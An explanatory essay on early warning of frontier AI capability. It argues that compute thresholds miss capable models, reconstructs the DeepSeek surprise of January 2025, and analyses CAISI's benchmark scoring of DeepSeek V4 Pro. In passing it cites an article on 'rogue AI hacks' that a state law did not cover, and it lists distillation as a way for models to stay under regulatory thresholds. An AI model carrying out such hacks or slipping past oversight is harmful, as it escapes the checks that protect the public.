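# Early warning of frontier AI capability without counting hardware

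## Why is counting chips not enough to see what AI can do?

Early warning of AI capability means learning what an AI system can do while there is still time to act. The abilities are often both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people patch it or break into it. A capability surprise occurs when decision-makers learn of an important ability too late to act on it. Lead time is the number of days between a usable signal and the event it warns of. Most of the worry is about frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

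Governments and researchers have often tracked hardware for early warning of what AI can do. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. Someone who cannot examine a model can still guess its ability from the amount of hardware used to train it. Such guesses were reasonable for years, but they are much less reliable now.

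### Basic terms

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model does well on its data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to perform 10^26 FLOP.

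A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. Some developers then publish the model's parameters. Anyone can download the resulting open-weight model, and nobody can undo the release. Other developers keep the parameters and sell access to the model.

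A developer can also use a model within the company, which is called internal deployment whether or not the public can use the same model. In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a chart that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model would not have appeared on any list of public models, but it scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude then on sale, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

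### Why compute became the proxy

Training compute became a useful indicator of AI capability because the two rose together. Researchers found scaling laws showing that a model's prediction errors shrink at a predictable rate as training compute grows, and fewer errors tended to mean more ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in frontier training compute at about 4.5 times a year since 2010. It cites estimates of 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, a factor of roughly 10,000. With such large gaps between generations, an observer could misestimate a model's compute by a factor of two or three and still rank the models correctly.

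The other attraction of compute was that a developer can calculate it before a training run starts, when there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler add that compute is cheap to calculate, and that a cloud company can confirm the figure without learning what the customer is training. A limit is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally ends up with a weaker model. And because training runs that use more compute cost more, a threshold exempts small developers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) also notes that large clusters are detectable and that a few manufacturers can refuse to sell the chips.

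### Algorithms get cheaper every year

Developers keep finding better architectures, data and training methods, so a given amount of compute produces more capable AI from one year to the next. Estimates of ability based only on chip counts miss this improvement.

The gain is hard to measure because AI tests soon become too easy, and old and new models rarely take the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing models and tests on one scale. Its formula gives a model's score on a test as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The paper fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The fit does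 not use compute, so one can then compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same C. The paper estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year.

Suppose a legislature wants to inspect every model above a certain level of ability. Reaching that level takes 10^26 FLOP with the best current methods, so the legislature sets its threshold there. A year later, a developer can reach the same level with 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and after two years with 2.8 × 10^24. A model as capable as those the law was written to catch now falls far below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 makes up for about 15 months of progress.

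The sixfold figure is itself uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and the choice matters a great deal:

| Years after the law passes | FLOP needed if efficiency grows 3× a year | 6× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

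By the end of the last column, a single A100 could do the work in under three weeks, which is a good reason to doubt that a rate of 60 could hold for long. But even the slowest rate makes a fixed threshold out of date within a couple of years.

A single yearly rate also hides how much efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help mainly in large runs. Developers who kept scaling up gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers saw gains not much better than those from improving hardware. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a technique might save about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If gains do depend on scale, the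 table describes large developers better than small ones. A threshold near the frontier would quickly become outdated, while a dangerous model trained on a handful of chips would remain further off than a sixfold yearly rate suggests.

### Ability that training compute barely registers

Pretraining once accounted for nearly all of a model's training compute and most of its ability. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total. They also cited evidence that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Their count would miss those improvements, but that gap seemed tolerable at the time.

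Much of the progress since then has come through it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model with heavy RL, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure pretraining on different data, and the index scores came from different test settings, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. The order is solid, because Ho and colleagues found the same one with public tests. On their scale, the three Sonnet models rise from 1.81 to 1.97 to 2.22, and o3 beats GPT-4.5 by 0.42. The frontier rose about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 equals about nine months of progress.

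Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached its 2.22 with a long allowance for reasoning before each answer, which is another way to gain ability without a larger training run. A user can let a model work through a problem at length, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. This takes extra compute when the model is used, which the training total doesn't include. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the dominant source of new capability at the frontier. Developers can also distil a model, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model then gains ability that its own training compute would not predict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways a capable model can stay under a threshold.

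Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in the best score on Epoch's index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took hold. A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. An analyst who extrapolated from pretraining compute alone would have had no reason to expect this acceleration.

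Open-weight models make this problem worse because anyone who downloads one can train it further or use more computation each time they run it. The model can therefore keep improving after every official count of its compute is finished.

### The outside estimates were wrong

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Companies normally keep such figures secret, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that a rule based on 10^26 alone can miss strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point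 for California's law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

McCandlish said that the lower threshold would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors', and that publishing the figures has a competitive downside. That makes the disclosure more credible than a company's usual remarks on regulation. By the arithmetic above, though, lowering the threshold to 10^25 gains little more than a year.

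A discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), shows how an informed outsider got the training compute wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, had earlier put Anthropic's Opus 4.x models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from what Anthropic charges for answers and the margin it probably earns. A common rule of thumb then estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, the rule gives 3 × 10^26. After the disclosure, Nesov thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Together, these two modest corrections move the estimate from well above the American threshold to below it.

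Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. The disclosure therefore shows that a model can advance the frontier while staying below that threshold, but not that the best model of 2026 did so.

Better chip counts would not have fixed the estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a best guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100, at the end of 2025, out of some 16 million worldwide. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. A training run at the threshold therefore uses a small part of what a large company owns, and the rest of the fleet serves customers, runs experiments and makes training data. The size of the fleet limits what the company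 could train, but it is very little help in working out what the company did train.

Public databases also have gaps. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that its dataset leaves out unannounced models and in 2023 had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. The dataset also treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, two Chinese models released within weeks of each other, as a single entry, because it counts training runs and DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

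### What the defenders of compute actually proposed

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an initial filter, not as a measure of danger. A developer whose model crosses the compute threshold notifies the regulator, somebody tests the model, and the necessary precautions are decided from the results. They expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and risk, and said that regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures. Several of the objections above therefore don't apply to their proposal. It is acceptable for a filter to catch harmless models, since this only leads to unnecessary tests.

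A filter must not miss the important models, because nobody then takes the closer look that was supposed to correct for the filter's crudeness. Kaplan's disclosure is damaging for that reason, and so was the case Pho (2026) described in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Lowering the compute threshold would catch models that a higher one misses, but it would also give inspectors many unremarkable models to examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also consider a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. But someone would have to know the size of the largest run, and the threshold would rise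 with spending even as efficiency gains reduced the compute needed for a given capability. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model will take 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would put the moving threshold at 1.5 × 10^26, above the training compute of most of the Claude models of 2026.

Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Researchers need chips to test ideas that later make training cheaper, and if the best ideas only prove useful at scale, a developer short of chips will find fewer of them. Chip counts are therefore decent evidence of who can advance quickly, but poor evidence of what a particular model can do this month.

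### Four steps between a signal and a response

For any kind of evidence to work as a warning, four things have to happen.

Early warning needs a signal, which exists only if somebody has run the test, kept the record or noticed the behaviour. Anthropic had the compute figures for its 2026 Claude models from the day each training run ended.

An early warning has to reach someone who can act on it. Those figures became public only in December, after the models were on sale. Until then, a regulator had at most the outside estimates.

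People who overestimated Claude's compute could still see how good Claude was by using it, but they overestimated the hardware that a rival or a hidden project would need to match it. The LessWrong thread discussed this problem because several proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters, which could miss a capable project that uses less hardware. Nesov replied that the most dangerous abilities may still take 10^26 FLOP or more, in which case such monitoring keeps some of its value.

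A warning must also leave time to respond, and how much time is enough depends on who is responding. A bank that learns of a new hacking ability may need a few weeks to patch its systems, so a lead time of 60 days is enough. If a legislature takes 15 months to cut a compute threshold tenfold while efficiency improves sixfold a year, the cut only offsets the efficiency gained in the meantime.

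## What could be known about DeepSeek before January 2025?

The hedge fund High-Flyer founded DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in 2023 and funded it. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. On 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell 17 percent, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* puts the loss in market value at $589 billion. Much of what investors and officials learned about DeepSeek that week had been public for at least a month, and some of it for 20 months.

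| Date | Event | Days before 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | A Chinese business outlet profiles High-Flyer and its chips | 615 |
| November 2023 | DeepSeek releases a model for writing code | 424 to 453 |
| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, an open-weight model | 266 |
| July 2024 | The same Chinese outlet interviews DeepSeek's founder | 180 to 210 |
| Autumn 2024 | US military staff download DeepSeek code (public only from 30 January 2025) | roughly 40 to 125 |
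| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek puts a preview of R1 online | 68 |
| 27 November 2024 | The founder's interview appears in English | 61 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 with a technical report | 32 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 7 |

### What each signal contained

Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that at most five companies in China owned more than 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and that High-Flyer was one of them. Waves took the count from another Chinese outlet and added that people in the industry regarded 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s as the minimum for training a large model from scratch. A reader in May 2023 could therefore learn that an obscure fund had the hardware to try training one, but not whether its engineers were any good. According to S&P Global, DeepSeek first drew attention in Europe and the US that November, with its code model.

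The V2 release was much more informative, and specialists noticed it within a day. In *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, an article for the chip-industry research newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote that V2 was better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run. They admired its new methods, which DeepSeek had not copied from Western companies, and wrote that Chinese companies were "now competitive". They also put V2's training compute at a twentieth of GPT-4's, for performance not far behind. That fraction is about right. V2 used 21 billion parameters per token and 8.1 trillion tokens of text, which comes to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule of thumb, against an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. But these points took up only a few paragraphs of an article mainly about OpenAI and Microsoft, so someone following China could easily have missed them.

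V2 was so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In July, Waves published a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The interviewer, Lily Yu, counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models and called DeepSeek the most discreet of them. Yu also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected Chinese models to become a force that nobody could ignore, like Chinese drones and electric cars.

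In November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek put a preview of its own, R1-Lite, online. A week later, ChinaTalk published *Deepseek*, an English translation of the July interview. Its introduction reported that R1-Lite had beaten o1 on several reasoning tests and called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch". From then on, an official who read no Chinese could have learned this from a single newsletter.

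US military personnel began downloading an early release of DeepSeek's software in autumn 2024, according to *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the Defense Department's security teams had raised no concern because the connection to China wasn't clear to them.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives V3's size, the amount of training text, the chips used, the hours they ran and the cost of training. Its test scores put V3 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored 59.1 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. It trailed both American models on factual questions in English, and Claude on software engineering. The report also contained a strong hint about DeepSeek's next release, R1. DeepSeek had improved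 V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of a model from its "R1 series", so a version of R1 was already in use inside the company at least 25 days before the public could download one.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company got from V3 to R1. The researchers took V3's base model, which had only been pretrained, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Training made answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, with each reward's difference from the average divided by the group's standard deviation. In an experimental version, R1-Zero, this training alone raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME and 71.5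 percent on the hardest part of GPQA.

### V3's training compute

As a formula, the same rule of thumb is C = 6ND, for N active parameters and D training tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. The active part has 37 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

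That is a third of the European threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26. A regulator who relied on either threshold would not have been told about V3, even by an honest developer.

Anyone who downloaded V3 could count its parameters. The number of training tokens came only from DeepSeek, but outsiders could check it against the company's other figures. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. To do 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time, each chip would have to do about 343 trillion a second, or about 35 percent of an H100's peak, which is ordinary for a large training run. The token count and the chip-hours both come from DeepSeek, so their agreement doesn't prove either one, but it does show that the low total didn't require extraordinary engineering.

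Turning V3 into a reasoning model added very little compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, and DeepSeek capped the answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then at 65,536. If every answer had reached its cap, the model would have generated 211 billion tokens, 1.4 percent as many as V3 was pretrained on. Each of these tokens took more compute than a pretraining token, because the model had to generate it as well as learn from it. Even so, this stage can hardly have taken more than a few percent of V3's compute, and it raised the AIME score fivefold.

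### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's famous training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of this, extending the length of text that V3 can handle for $238,000, and the training after that for $10,000.

The same passage of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* warns that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips, and it predates R1's release. Much of the coverage in January ignored the warning. Bloomberg's Pentagon story, for instance, refers to a model that DeepSeek "says it developed for less than US$6mil".

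Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compare treating $6 million as the full cost of V3 to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware during the company's history, and put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They accept DeepSeek's figure as the rent on 2,048 chips for 57 days, but reject the idea that anyone with $6 million could have produced V3.

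A fair comparison is between single training runs. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) cites an estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP for the same model, about 11 times V3's compute. Fist, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington research organisation, told a House subcommittee that V3 was close to the industry's usual trend, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year.

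Fist's own numbers suggest a bigger departure from the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished training about eight months before V3, which explains a factor of 2.5 at a fourfold yearly rate, or 3.3 at the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. Either rate leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Part of that is probably real ingenuity at DeepSeek, and part may be an error in the estimate for Claude, since outsiders later overestimated Anthropic's 2026 models.

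Some of V3's ability may also have come from other companies' compute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although they say they did not add such text on purpose. Patel and colleagues also think some of the data came from OpenAI's models. If V3 learned much from those answers, the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP understates the compute behind the result because it leaves out OpenAI's share, but neither source gives a way to measure by how much.

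### What outsiders knew about the chips

High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the US restricted their export. At 40 percent of peak speed, these chips alone could perform 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about a month. So the hardware that Waves described in May 2023 was already enough, in theory, for a training run of V3's size. An analyst who counted DeepSeek's chips correctly would have known that such a run was possible, but not that the resulting model would rival GPT-4o.

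DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia designed this chip to comply with the American export rules of October 2022 by slowing the connections between chips but not their arithmetic. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover the H800 a year later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it plausible that DeepSeek bought its H800s legally during that year.

The size of the whole fleet is much less certain. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. CSET notes that DeepSeek could only have obtained H100s by smuggling, because the US had controlled that chip since its launch. The Hopper family also includes the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. Patel and colleagues complain that people misreported their figure as 50,000 H100s, and Mok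 writes of 50,000 H800s. Each version leads to a different conclusion about whether export controls failed.

### Capability, cost and the reaction

Three things surprised people in January 2025, and the warning time for each was very different.

DeepSeek's ability surprised people who thought Chinese companies were years behind. Fist puts DeepSeek's most impressive work about eight months behind the American frontier, counting from the reported end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training to the release of V3. The gap is six months if counted from Claude's public release in June 2024. In reasoning, the gap was smaller. DeepSeek previewed R1 about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and released it about four months after that announcement.

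However, R1 was not the best reasoning model anyone had shown, since OpenAI had already published stronger results for o3. Google had also released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1. It beat R1 on the three tests for which Google gave scores, though Patel and colleagues caution that three tests give an incomplete picture. They also say that DeepSeek left out comparisons in which R1 did not lead. These details make R1 less remarkable, but DeepSeek was still catching up remarkably fast, and the preview gave 68 days' notice of that.

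The low cost should have been the least surprising of the three. In May 2024, DeepSeek had come close to GPT-4 with V2, using a twentieth of the compute, and V3 used about three times as much compute as V2. Anyone who took the SemiAnalysis article seriously had 265 days' warning. Most of the shock came from people mistaking the rental cost of one training run for the cost of building an AI company.

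The market reaction came with almost no warning. Nothing technical happened on 27 January. V3's price had been public for 32 days and R1's scores for seven, and Nvidia's shares had not collapsed over either. But DeepSeek had since reached a wider audience. Its free chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, as Fortune (2025) reported, and people who had never read a technical report were trying the model for themselves.

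Investors feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Patel and colleagues argued that it would increase demand, because cheaper AI attracts more use, and said this was already raising rental prices for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares rose about 9 percent the next day but remained about 10 percent below their level before the fall. Even someone who knew everything about DeepSeek's models could not have predicted when these price changes would happen.

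Officials reacted in the same week. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) reports that the National Security Council was examining DeepSeek by 28 January and that President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. Late that evening, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks moved to block DeepSeek's website, which employees had been using on their work computers for at least two days. The Navy had already banned DeepSeek the previous Friday, over security and ethical concerns about its origin and use.

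### Why was Washington surprised?

The mildest explanation is that DeepSeek was less surprising than it seemed. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collects the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank Froman leads. Froman reports that other people saw an overreaction, arguing that DeepSeek may have used more compute and money than it admitted. Rush Doshi, one of the fellows, describes two camps. The "downplayers" think that DeepSeek relied on a hidden supply of chips, so export controls still matter. The "hypers" think it got around the controls by smuggling or invention, so the controls are a mistake.

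Investors overreacted in their one-day judgment of Nvidia. That description fits Washington less well, because the problem there was that officials had no settled view of DeepSeek to begin with. Learning that DeepSeek had secretly used far more hardware would not be reassuring either, since it would mean the US government had missed the hardware as well as the model.

The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that US intelligence failed. It grants that most intelligence work is classified, so outsiders can't know what the agencies knew. But senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that no analyst had told them what DeepSeek had achieved and what it meant. The article cites the Chinese profiles of 2023, SemiAnalysis, and Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which subsidises computing for AI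 developers with up to 250 million yuan a year.

The evidence is uneven. The subsidies in Hangzhou could have pointed to any of the city's companies, and they single out DeepSeek only in hindsight. According to Bloomberg, people at the Pentagon had downloaded DeepSeek's code while the department's security teams did not realise that it was Chinese. This supports something closer to the reverse of the article's view that the early users were a sign that some national security staff understood DeepSeek's abilities. However, the article overstates the difficulty of finding DeepSeek when it allows that this might have been a search for a needle in a haystack. There were seven start-ups by the count in Yu's interview, so a single analyst could have followed all of them, along with the big Chinese technology companies.

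In an article for Fox News, Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence, call DeepSeek a near-miss, meaning that the surprise was real but unlikely to give China a lasting advantage. They argue that American intelligence agencies were surprised because they focus on foreign countries and never developed a strong ability to compare foreign technology with what American companies have. The government also struggles to keep up with breakthroughs now that they come from private companies and universities rather than government laboratories, where officials could see them.

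This is a serious weakness, but in DeepSeek's case, V3's technical report had already compared the model's scores with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and anyone could pay a few dollars to use the American models and check. The gap that Rice and Zegart describe would matter far more if the developer of the best American or Chinese model kept it private.

DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known, but Fist concludes that the government lacked people who could interpret this information. Its first reaction therefore depended entirely on DeepSeek's description of its own model. Fist wants a dedicated team that includes people who have worked on the largest models. Such people are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government, Fist notes, while the median federal scientist or engineer is over 45.

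Fist's explanation fits the dates best of the four. From 26 December, a small team could have downloaded V3, run the standard tests in a few days, worked out the compute from two published numbers and written a page on what the $5.6 million excluded. CAISI did not test DeepSeek's models until months after the shock. But expertise alone would not have been enough. Patel and Nishball had it and published their findings in May, and SemiAnalysis kept writing about DeepSeek for months. Someone in government also had to be responsible for reading such work and telling a senior official why it mattered.

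Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking reporters in the week of the crash, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" He was asking this even though V3 had been free to download for a month.

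## How is a model's capability measured, and what does the measurement miss?

The direct way to answer Senator Warner's question is to test the model. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this for a later DeepSeek model, the open-weight V4 Pro, and published the results on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own figures implied that V4 was about two months behind the best American models, while CAISI's implied about eight. The two can differ this much even if neither made up a number, because the result depends on which tests are included and how the tester combines them.

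### From many tests to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning that CAISI believed their tasks were not in the models' training data. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and the other was a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

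| Domain | Benchmark | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
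| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | 46 | no result |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing. CAISI's formula resembles the one that Ho and colleagues use, but it applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

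p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where σ is the logistic function. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Since it estimates the difficulties as well, a model that took only hard tests does not suffer for its low percentages. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks this way, giving the five domains equal weight.

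CAISI set the scale so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of solving it. A lead of d points therefore multiplies the odds by 3^(d/200). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, so its odds are about 3 to 1, and it solves the task 75 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds are 12.5 to 1, and it solves the task 93 percent of the time. On a harder task that V4 solves 10 percent of the time, Opus 4.6 succeeds 25 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 58 percent.

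CAISI puts the margin of error at 28 points for V4's score and 27 for Opus's. If those errors are independent, Opus's 75 percent could be anything from 71 to 79. V4's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points, less than their combined margin of about 54, so we can't be confident from this test which of the two is better.

Opus doesn't have three times V4's odds on any benchmark in the table. The biggest ratio is about two, on ARC-AGI-2. This is mostly because averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the gap between models look smaller than it is on any one task. Suppose V4 solves 90 percent of the easy half of a benchmark and 10 percent of the hard half, for an average of 50 percent. A model with triple the odds on every task would solve 96 percent of the easy half and 25 percent of the hard half. Its average would be only 61 percent, which is about 1.5 times V4's odds.

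### Two months or eight?

Capability lag is the time between one developer or country reaching a measured level of capability and another reaching it. CAISI estimated it by plotting each model's combined score against its release date, with one trend line for the best American models and another for the best Chinese ones. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. But in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

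CAISI reran one of DeepSeek's reported tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. The disagreement comes from tests DeepSeek left out, especially PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking benchmark, on which V4 trailed badly. Statistical noise does not explain it. If V4 matches GPT-5, the American frontier rose about 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so V4's margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

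The choice of tests matters far more than that. Opus averages 71 percent across the five domains in the table, and V4 averages 63. Without hacking and abstract reasoning, the averages are 82 and 79, so someone who cares mainly about science and mathematics could reasonably conclude that V4 had almost caught up with Opus.

CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not pick them by their results. That is the right thing to do, and DeepSeek doesn't appear to have done it. But tests chosen in advance can still favour what American companies happen to be good at. CAISI had described five of the nine benchmarks in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, and on those five V4 beats Opus three times and never trails by more than five points. Nearly all of the gap comes from three newer tests. One innocent explanation is that the older tests had become too easy to show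 a gap. Every model in the table scores at least 90 percent on the three mathematics contests.

Outsiders can't check the PortBench result, because publishing the private tasks would spoil them for future tests. When the evaluation came out, CAISI had promised a detailed description of the test but not yet published one. V4's hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the fitted formula to estimate the results of the others.

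Some of the distrust is political. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that CAISI probably has its own agenda, and contrasts CAISI's widening gap between American and Chinese models with a roughly constant one on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because CAISI's text describes a fairly steady American lead of about eight months. When frontier progress speeds up, a steady lag in months becomes a growing gap in points, and the article's "widening" describes CAISI's gap in points better than its gap in months.

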